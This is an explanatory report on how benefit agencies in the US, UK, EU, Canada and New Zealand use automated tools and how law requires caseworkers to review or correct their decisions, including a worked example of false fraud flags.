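# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Public Benefits: Caseworker Review and Access to a Person

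## How benefit agencies use automated tools, and where staff come in

Human oversight of automated decisions in public benefits means that agency staff check software's output before it changes someone's payments, or can correct the result afterwards. Agencies that pay for food, health care and living costs now use software to register applications, read documents, compare records, work out entitlements, pick claims for checking and answer telephones. They usually say that a person makes the final decision. That person is a caseworker, who handles claims and can decide them or prepare the decision. How much this assurance means depends on when the caseworker gets involved and what they can do at that point.

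Most of the evidence comes from a few large programmes. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) gives low-income US residents a monthly payment for food. It reached more than 37 million people in March 2026, according to WTOP's *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Medicaid, which the states run under federal rules, is US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Universal Credit helps with living costs for people in Britain who earn little, are out of work or cannot work. It had 8.40 million claimants in December 2025, according to LBC's *Universal Credit claimants spike by more than 1 million in 2025*. US Social Security disability benefits include SSDI, for workers who can no longer work because of a medical condition, and SSI, for older and disabled people on low incomes. Together they support about 16 million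 people, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Chaos as 7,100 Sacked Workers Leave Disability Claims in Purgatory*.

### How far the tools have spread

Much of the recent American interest in automated tools is financial. The national SNAP payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits paid, was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 percent or more may have to pay between 5 and 15 percent of the cost of its SNAP benefits, which the federal government now covers in full.

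Several states are using or buying AI tools to help run food assistance. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake reported in late 2026 that Michigan already runs cases through AI before approving them. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, which it expects to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning, and seven members of Congress objected that the technology was "relatively unproven". In *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*, Stratman reported that New York City has a tool, built with the consultancy McKinsey, that looks for mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case. Beyond food assistance, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* described chatbots that answer Medicaid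 questions in some states and a New Hampshire project with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, has used a fraud-prediction model on requests for advance payments since 2021. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, estimated that the model profiled around one million people in one year. The department also scans the roughly two million messages sent each month through Universal Credit's online journal, looking for words that suggest a risk of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). *Getting people involved in welfare automation* reports that AUTO-WELF, a research project covering eight countries including Estonia and Portugal, found tools ranging from fixed decision trees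 to language models and risk scores.

News reports like these are better evidence of purchases and pilots than of daily use, and agencies abandon some pilots. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had presented as examples of AI's promise two months earlier.

### One claim from application to recheck

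Denise, an invented claimant, is a home care aide with two children and hours that change every week. She applies for SNAP online. The tools described below are real, but they come from several states and a few are from other programmes, so her claim passes through more software than a typical one would. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, lists many of them among the tools states were already using.

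The agency first has to establish who Denise is and whether it already has a file on her. New Mexico does part of this job with a bot, which is software that repeats fixed clerical steps inside an existing computer system. If the eligibility system already holds the applicant's record, the bot registers the application; if not, an employee does. This relies on data matching, in which software compares fields in two sets of records and reports whether they match. Data matching can link Denise to an old file, but it doesn't show why her surname differs between the two records.

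The next step is to process the applicant's pay slips and lease. Kentucky uses a document reader that turns scanned images into text and loads them into the eligibility system, and a worker then assigns them to a case. Social Security has a more ambitious tool for disability claims, which, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, analyses health records and helps the staff who judge those claims find relevant clinical passages. Neither tool assesses whether a claim should succeed, but a hurried reader may never see a passage that the software fails to pick out.

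A caseworker then interviews Denise and asks about the weeks when she had no shifts. A chatbot for staff can help at this stage. Government Executive (2026) described one for SNAP that answers caseworkers' questions, such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, in plain language with sources and suggested next steps. The Social Security Administration has built a similar tool, and its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said that frontline staff use it every day. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reported that before the tool existed, employees who could not find a policy sometimes resorted to Google. If Denise calls to ask how her application is going, a chatbot may answer her. Kentucky and Ohio use chatbots for such enquiries, and Arizona has a voice agent that routes calls and takes down periodic reports.

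A rules engine, a program that contains the benefit rules as conditions and formulas, uses household size, income and deductions to determine eligibility and calculate a monthly amount. The same inputs always give the same answer. Universal Credit relies on rules engines more heavily than most benefits do. *Universal Credit and automated decision making* traces how automated systems took over the core work of determining eligibility, assessing entitlement and calculating payment from human decision makers.

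Before anyone approves the claim, more software may check the case. A risk score estimates, from patterns in past claims, how likely this one is to contain an error or fraud. Nevada's system produces such scores so that workers can start with the highest-risk cases. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that Britain's advances model was trained on past fraudulent claims, scores each new claimant, and sends those above a threshold to staff. The Social Security Administration (2024) instead uses a score to find disability applications that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is readily available, and moves them up the queue. A case reader is software that goes through a whole file and lists apparent inconsistencies. Michigan's uses a mixture of AI and fixed rules, and a language model makes it possible to include the notes that caseworkers write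 in ordinary prose.

The caseworker now approves or refuses the claim, and Denise gets a notice with the result. Software also helps produce some notices. DWP tried and abandoned a tool that summarised evidence for decision letters on a disability benefit. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP cases with state and federal death records. If a person living alone matches a record perfectly, the bot updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action.

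Some months later, Denise must file a periodic report that states whether anything has changed. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico let software process reports that show no change. Reports that are incomplete or show a change go to a worker, as Denise's does because her hours never stay the same. In Britain, DWP is testing a machine-learning model that chooses Universal Credit claims for a fresh check. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported the test and the department's assurance that its staff will decide every case selected.

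### Four places for a person

Agencies describe all of this as software that assists staff. The phrase covers jobs that have little in common.

In the most familiar arrangement, a caseworker decides the claim with advice from software. Denise's caseworker has the file open, has spoken to her, and would have examined the claim even without the software. The software supplies a policy answer, a passage from a document or a recommendation, which here means any output that suggests how a claim should be decided, including a score or a category. The caseworker can end up simply following the advice, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

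Some software flags claims for staff to examine, so the caseworker opens the file knowing that something may be wrong. Georgia's bot, for instance, fills in the renewal form for some households, compares the application with information already in the system, and flags mismatches for a worker. Flagging directs limited staff time to claims where the software has detected a possible problem, but mistakes it cannot detect may get no extra attention. The caseworker also has to work out whether a flag points to an error in the claim or in the records.

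When a system decides alone, staff don't review individual files. They supervise the system by sampling its decisions, watching totals, and stopping it when the totals look wrong. Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic technology organisation Code for America, suggested to Axios that agencies try a program in small counties first and then watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Such drops show up only in the totals, after people have lost money. How much this matters depends on what the system can do by itself. When the Illinois bot accepts a no-change report, a payment continues. The Texas bot can trigger the end of a payment without a caseworker reviewing the file, but only when the death records match perfectly and the household has one member. Someone listed in those records by mistake would learn of it from the notice.

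That person's remedy is to appeal after the decision, either to another official in the agency or to an independent judge, depending on the process. This is the only one of the four jobs that begins with the claimant, so it doesn't help people who don't appeal. Someone must also reconstruct what the software did. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care under Medicaid, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". The Food and Nutrition Service asks states that want to use AI in SNAP to explain how they will audit the technology's individual actions when a claimant appeals.

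A single claim can pass through several of these arrangements, so a general promise that staff decide may not apply to all of them. DWP's promise covers the cases that its model selects for review, but not the routine monthly calculation of everybody's Universal Credit, which software performs. This difference has legal consequences because European and UK data protection law has separate rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

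### Judgement and its costs

Even if a rules engine never miscounts, staff are still needed to judge irregular income. Denise's pay slips show 12 hours one week and 38 the next, and somebody has to estimate what she will earn next month. Gina Plata-Nino of the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, told a House subcommittee that payment errors often come from "complicated rules, changing work hours, missing paperwork, outdated systems or agency mistakes". She was speaking as an advocate, but a quality control expert at the association that represents the state agencies gave much the same account in CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, saying that the errors are mostly unintentional and the policy is very complex.

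A correct calculation can still give a misleading picture of someone's income. A British worker paid every four weeks gets thirteen pay packets a year, so one monthly Universal Credit assessment will usually include two of them and make the worker's income look unusually high. Records can also disagree. Axios reported that people can lose benefits for which they qualify because of slightly different income figures on two aid applications. Data matching will find the difference, but someone then has to ask about it. Exceptions are even harder to handle. SNAP's work rules excuse people who are unfit for employment, but a claimant with untreated depression may have no document that proves it. Disability claims go through what the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) calls a "complex, multi-step determination process", and the impairment that entitles someone to help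 may also stop them from describing it on a form.

Child welfare offers some evidence on how software copes with such cases. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency and ran language tools, including the model Llama 3.1, over caseworkers' notes to track whether families were meeting the goals in their plans. The tools could signal progress and deviations, but they missed the cases that depended on discretionary judgement grounded in social work training, where staff most wanted help. Child welfare work differs from benefits work, and Llama 3.1 is well behind the models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of the limits of language models in general. A stronger model would probably read the notes better, but it would still lack any information missing from them.

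The classic account of this kind of judgement is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He observed that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more work than time, and that their rules conflict or don't cover every case, so they develop routines for deciding whom to believe, which missing documents to chase and whom to hurry along. Lipsky argued that these routines together are the policy, whatever the statute says, because they are all the public encounters. On that view, a state's policy on irregular earnings is whatever its caseworkers do with pay slips like Denise's. Software moves some of this discretion to the people who configure it. Whoever sets the threshold on Britain's advances model affects about a million people a year without speaking to any of them.

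Caseworker discretion can lead to inconsistent and unfair decisions. Two caseworkers can reach different figures from the same pay slips, and one may accept a landlord's word while another refuses it because of the claimant's accent. For *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss, Fording and Houser gave welfare case managers in Florida invented case descriptions and found that a discrediting detail made the managers more likely to recommend a penalty for Black and Latina clients, but not for white ones. Moon and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe more consistent and objective service as agencies' main motive for buying software. Rules engines do deliver consistency, but the gain from risk scores is less certain because a model trained on past cases can reproduce the prejudice of the people who handled them.

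SNAP rules reserve decisions that call for judgement for merit system personnel, public employees whom the state hires under civil-service rules. A state need only notify the Food and Nutrition Service of bots that follow fixed rules, but it needs approval beforehand for machine learning and for tools that flag case records for extra review. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the agency told states that they could apply to test using other staff to certify claims, which goes well beyond the screening, application help and document gathering that such staff may already do.

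## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

The merit-staff rule in SNAP depends on who employs the person making the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018, has a test that is more demanding on paper. Under Article 22, a decision counts as made by a person only if that person had some real influence on the outcome.

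### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or health. Refusing, cutting or stopping a benefit has legal effects because it changes what the state owes the claimant. Picking a claim for an extra check is harder to classify. The effect is slight if payments continue while a caseworker reviews the claim, but a family may miss a rent payment if the money stops until the check ends.

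The Court of Justice of the EU reads the regulation's right not to be subject to such decisions as a prohibition. The word "right" sounds as if the claimant has to object, but an agency can break the rule even if nobody complains.

An agency may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. Benefit agencies rely on authorisation by law, because a benefit isn't a contract and consent is hardly free when someone could lose their income by refusing. Since 2017, for instance, Germany's social code has allowed fully automated decisions when nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss.

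When a solely automated decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. One of the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but don't bind anyone, includes human intervention among the safeguards to expect in every case. The binding text leaves national legislatures more room, so a claimant who wants a person to look at an automated refusal has to find that right in national law. An agency can use health data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and in either case it needs suitable safeguards.

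Putting an employee at the end of the process may not be enough to take an agency's decision outside these rules. The regulation doesn't define "solely", but under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the regulation. The Dutch regulator has since published more detailed criteria. Under the European guidelines, review by a caseworker who can formally reverse a refusal but sees only a red mark and a deadline probably doesn't count as human involvement.

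### When a score is itself the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference agency. SCHUFA had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only advised the lender, and that the lender had made the decision.

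The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions and the bank couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

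How far this ruling applies to benefit risk scores is unclear. It concerns contracts, although the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on them. It also involves two organisations, whereas a benefit agency often produces the score and decides the claim itself. The agency then can't blame an outside bureau, and the question is again whether its own caseworker had a real influence. Some benefit systems do resemble the credit case. Counsel describes a British scheme in which DWP gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends lists of flagged claimants to local authorities for review. If an authority in an EU country received such a list and cut the payments of nearly everyone on it, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA.

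The effect of a high score also matters. With Britain's advances model, the score determines who gets checked, but whether it also determines who gets refused depends on what staff do next. If they refuse 95 of every 100 flagged claims, they may be deferring to the score, or the score may be very accurate and they may have checked each claim properly. The court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would show what caseworkers looked at and how many wrongly flagged claims they caught.

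Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a similar problem two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The country's employment service had built a system that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work, which affected the help they would get. The data protection authority had banned the system, but a lower court lifted the ban because advisers would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't established how far the prediction would determine what advisers did. A court can therefore examine whether staff decide in practice when an agency promises that they will.

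### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also clarified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The contract change would hardly affect benefits. The change from a right to a permission could matter more, because courts have based their interpretation of Article 22 on the existing wording.

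National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the restructuring. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop it, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) restored the right and kept the exception for decisions that national law authorises. In Parliament, a joint committee draft in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

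None of these texts is law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Parliament should settle its own in February. As of 24 November, talks between the two couldn't begin, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The original Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment therefore still apply.

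### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. It puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Under point 5(a) of Annex III, these include AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A system stays on this list even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence the outcome, but it never exempts a listed system that profiles people, as a risk score for claimants does. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If Denise lived in the EU, an ordinary rules engine could refuse her claim without anyone looking at it, and Article 22 would apply but the AI Act wouldn't.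 The AI Act does cover a risk score that an attentive caseworker checks, but Article 22 probably doesn't.

Article 14 deals with how the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, must design it. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
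- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the benefit agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The agency must tell claimants that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision with legal effects.

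These duties make human review possible but do not guarantee it in any one case. Article 14 requires a way to override the output, and Article 26 requires someone competent to use it. Neither article sets a minimum time per claim or requires a person to open every file. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for biometric identification.

The duties also haven't started. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate law, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for benefit systems until 2 December 2027. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* confirmed in November that it was in force. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributed the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and unprepared national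 authorities. Older tools may have longer, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line. For now, a claimant in the EU who wants a person involved has to rely on data protection law and national benefit law.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A puts into UK statute an idea from European regulators' guidelines, that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

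However, failing that test now has milder consequences than before. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy. An agency can usually make solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions that a statute authorises, so a British claimant has a clearer right to human intervention than Article 22 itself gives someone in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that stricter rules remain for health data and other sensitive information. Disability benefits depend on health data.

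The Act names only one factor that anyone deciding whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, which is how far the decision resulted from profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that people are or aren't meaningfully involved in particular kinds of case. A government could use this power to say that token checks don't count, or that a light check is enough.

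For now, the detail comes from the regulator's draft guidance. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published for consultation on 31 March, explains when the new articles apply and what each safeguard requires. According to the law firm Wiggin, it proposes a broad meaning for "decision". A score could therefore arguably be a decision in Britain too, although SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts because it came after Brexit. In recruitment, according to Chambers, the regulator expects a person to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change the outcome.

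The ICO's *Human review*, part of its advice on auditing AI, calls for reviewers to have manageable caseloads, enough time, proper training and some independence, and for every override to be logged with the reasons for it. A benefit agency could check itself against that list fairly easily. Many organisations would probably struggle to meet it. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

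Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows British benefit decisions to be made by an official or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The official is responsible for running the computer and needn't look at the claim. This suits the monthly Universal Credit calculation, which staff couldn't do by hand. Counsel suggests, though this isn't a court ruling, that a fully automated process with little human oversight might breach the Act because nobody would really be responsible for the computer. The Act also predates systems that learn from past cases. It is harder to take responsibility for such a system than for a formula when nobody in the department can trace how it reached its decisions.

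### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Claimants have constitutional and statutory rights to a hearing, but the main federal protection before a decision is the rule about staff. For SNAP, that rule comes from the Food and Nutrition Act. Federal regulations also bar volunteers and other outsiders from conducting the certification interview or deciding eligibility. If a state breaks the rules, the Food and Nutrition Service can demand a correction and withhold part of the federal money for running the programme.

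Merit rules exist to keep political favouritism and private profit out of public employment, and they do little to regulate the quality of a review. A civil servant who accepts every recommendation unread still satisfies the rule about who decides. The Food and Nutrition Service's requirement that states get approval for machine learning addresses review quality more directly, because it lets federal officials ask what the caseworker will actually do.

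Medicaid's rule applies to agencies. A state's Medicaid agency can delegate eligibility decisions only to another government body that employs its staff on merit. Federal rules also require states to renew people's coverage using information the state already holds, where it is sufficient, before asking for forms. Software can do this without a worker opening the file. This helps people who still qualify keep their coverage without paperwork, but it also means a programme can reserve decisions for merit-staffed agencies while staff never look at many of the cases.

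In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to critical government services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo covers the Social Security Administration but not the state offices that run SNAP and Medicaid. Two federal departments published AI guidance for those offices in 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

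New York came close to requiring human review of benefit decisions by statute. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as the legislature passed it in 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review, and required regular impact assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but an amendment in early 2025 removed most of these provisions. The final text mainly provides for an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of the software that agencies use in employment decisions, and protection for public employees. Descriptions of the Act as requiring human review of benefit decisions fit the original bill better than the current law.

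The job protection still matters because human review needs staff, and the protection helps to keep them. An agency may not use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their jobs, reduces their hours or wages, takes over their existing duties or weakens their collective agreements. But a state could comply fully and still give its caseworkers no time to question a recommendation.

### Canada and New Zealand

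Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when the stakes are higher. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire that produces an impact score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores up to 25 percent are Level I, up to 50 Level II, up to 75 Level III, and anything higher Level IV. At Levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision.

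The grading concentrates staff time on decisions that do lasting harm if they are wrong. However, a department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for reducing risk, through measures such as consultation and data checks, has its impact score reduced by 15 percent. A system that scores 55 percent would then drop from Level III to Level II, where no person has to decide. This is a weakness because, even if the precautions are good, a wrong refusal affects the claimant as much as before. The directive also doesn't bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

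New Zealand's benefit agency, the Ministry of Social Development, wrote its own *Automated Decision-Making Standard* and last reviewed it in 2026. The standard applies when software makes a decision about a person's entitlement, obligations or sanctions without "substantial human involvement". The ministry already automatically renews Jobseeker Support for people who meet all the criteria and have no outstanding issues. Before it automates a decision, it must assess accuracy and bias, and the automation must not make services harder to reach. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce the bias, it must bring people back into the process.

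Most human review under this standard happens after someone challenges a decision. The ministry must provide a channel for challenges that is easy to use and separate from its contact point for general enquiries. The challenges must be handled by people who have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond what the automated part of the process considered. The second power is especially valuable because a reviewer who could only repeat the software's calculation would miss errors in the ministry's records, such as a wrong figure for someone's wages.

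The standard is less strict in other respects. The official accountable for an automated process, called the business owner, can accept the legal risks of automating a discretionary decision and any remaining risk of bias. That official may also be the person who most wants the project to go ahead. The chief executive can approve exceptions to the whole standard, and a full compliance review is due only once every three years unless the risks justify more frequent reviews. Regular monitoring between reviews must be proportionate to the risk, and the ministry must agree how to pay for it before the system starts.

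### Who must be involved, and when

| Rule | Who must be involved | When | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with real influence on the outcome, unless an exception applies | Before the decision; afterwards if the safeguards provide for it | Regulators can order changes; claimants can go to court and seek compensation; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined |
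| EU AI Act | Trained overseers with authority to override or stop the system | While the system is in use; duties start on 2 December 2027 | Authorities can order corrections or withdrawal; each country decides how far fines apply to public bodies |
| UK data protection law | A person who can intervene in a solely automated decision | When the claimant asks; stricter conditions apply beforehand for health data | The ICO can order changes or impose fines; claimants can seek compensation |
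| UK Social Security Act 1998 | An official responsible for the computer | While it operates; no check of each claim | Claimants can appeal against the decision or challenge its legality in court |
| SNAP merit-staff rule | Merit system personnel | At the interview and the eligibility decision | The federal government can demand a correction and withhold administrative funds |
| Medicaid merit-staff rule | A government agency with merit staff | When the agency determines eligibility; no check of each file | The federal government can withhold funds |
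| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained operators and overseers in federal agencies | During use, and on review or appeal where appropriate | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
| New York LOADinG Act, as amended | No general requirement for a reviewer in benefit cases | Job protection applies whenever an agency uses AI | No dedicated penalty; employees would rely on labour and civil-service remedies |
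| Canada's directive | A human decision-maker at Levels III and IV | At set points in the process and at the final decision | Internal government sanctions; claimants can ask a court to review the decision |
| New Zealand's standard | Staff with power to correct the decision | After a challenge, or earlier if the ministry can't control bias | The ministry must fix the problem or bring people into the process; the standard sets no penalty |

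## How software chooses which claims staff examine

Most of these rules govern the decision on a claim or a later challenge to it. An agency chooses which claims to examine before then, and it can leave that choice to software while truthfully promising that a person decides every case the software picks. Britain uses a model this way for advances, which are loans against a new claimant's first Universal Credit payment, normally due after five weeks. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" because an employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The system approves other requests automatically unless another fraud control stops them. Staff therefore decide only the requests that software selects, and their review doesn't cover how it selected them.

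### What selection costs the claimant

The delay is usually short for advances. When staff approved a request that the model had marked as high risk, the median claimant got the money the day after asking, compared with the same day for claimants whom no fraud control had stopped. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people generally ask for an advance because they can't wait.

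Universal Credit's Targeted Case Reviews, which recheck claims already in payment, ask claimants for much more. *DWP's Targeted Case Review* (Stevens) says they build on an earlier exercise that rechecked 900,000 awards DWP had made under relaxed rules during the pandemic. Claimants must send evidence within 14 days or risk losing the benefit, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that studies the reviews. *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* (Polish Express) reports that the documents they need are often several years old. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the reviews, draws on interviews with 22 claimants and raises doubts about whether the process can stay fair. In *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments in drive to protect people*, DWP insists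 that the reviews are not fraud investigations, though they may feel that way to claimants.

British regulations also let DWP suspend payments to people who don't supply information it requests. Some agencies have stopped payments before asking for information. In the winter of 2020–21, California's unemployment agency halted payments on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later estimated that about 600,000 of them were legitimate.

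### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims and 300 of them are wrong. Its software flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flags here, about one in five, point to a real error. The other 970 are false flags, meaning the flagged claims turn out to be correct. Most flags are false even though the software hasn't malfunctioned, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by more than 32 to 1. A tenth of the correct claims is therefore far more claims than four fifths of the wrong ones.

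Catching more of the wrong claims would barely raise the share of flags that are right. If the software flagged all 300, that share would be about 24 percent. For half the flags to be right at the software's current catch rate, the agency would have to cut the share of correct claims it flags from 10 percent to about 2.5 percent. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common errors are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the same software would produce 1,600 true flags and 800 false ones, so a vendor's success in one programme is a poor guide to another. The problem is worse for deliberate fraud, which is rarer than error. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, said in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that developers have few real fraud cases to learn from, so their tools both miss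 fraud and flag honest people.

Caseworkers then have to sort the 240 true flags from the 970 false ones, with limited time for each. Even if they upheld every true flag and cleared nine in ten of the false ones, they would still take money from 97 people who were entitled to it, and more than a quarter of their adverse decisions would be wrong.

### Comparing flagged claims with random ones

Whether one correct flag in five is a good result depends on how many errors staff would have found without the software. An agency that opens only flagged files can't know that. In the example, 1,210 claims picked at random would include about 36 wrong ones, so the software finds between six and seven times as many errors as random selection would. But if a fifth of all claims contained an error, staff would find about 240 errors in 1,210 randomly chosen files, and the agency could choose files that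 way and save the cost of the software.

The remedy is to add randomly chosen claims to the ones the software flags, preferably without telling staff which are which. Staff who know a file was flagged may search it harder or treat an innocent gap as suspicious, which makes the software look better than it is. Random cases also reveal what the software misses. In the example, checking 1,000 unflagged files would find about seven of the 60 wrong claims the software missed.

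For advances, DWP sends staff a random sample that includes requests the model considered low risk, and it does not tell them the risk rating or that the model made the referral. In 2024–25, staff judged requests fraudulent 2.9 times as often among those the model rated high risk as in the random sample. DWP says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed 2.

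This is a sound design, and few benefit agencies have published anything like it. The published result is less useful because it is a ratio, which doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. If 3 percent of requests were fraudulent, fewer than one in ten flags from a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be correct. The assessment gives no count of false flags. When an MP asked whether DWP collects data on false positives, the minister Andrew Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, replied that "algorithmic fraud detection tool" isn't a term the department uses, and referred to the assessment.

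DWP also counts a flag as correct whenever an employee declines the request, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant improves the model's score.

### Whom the advances model flags

DWP withheld the early results of a fairness analysis on the ground that publishing them might help fraudsters. Public Law Project criticised this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* and later obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information rules. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

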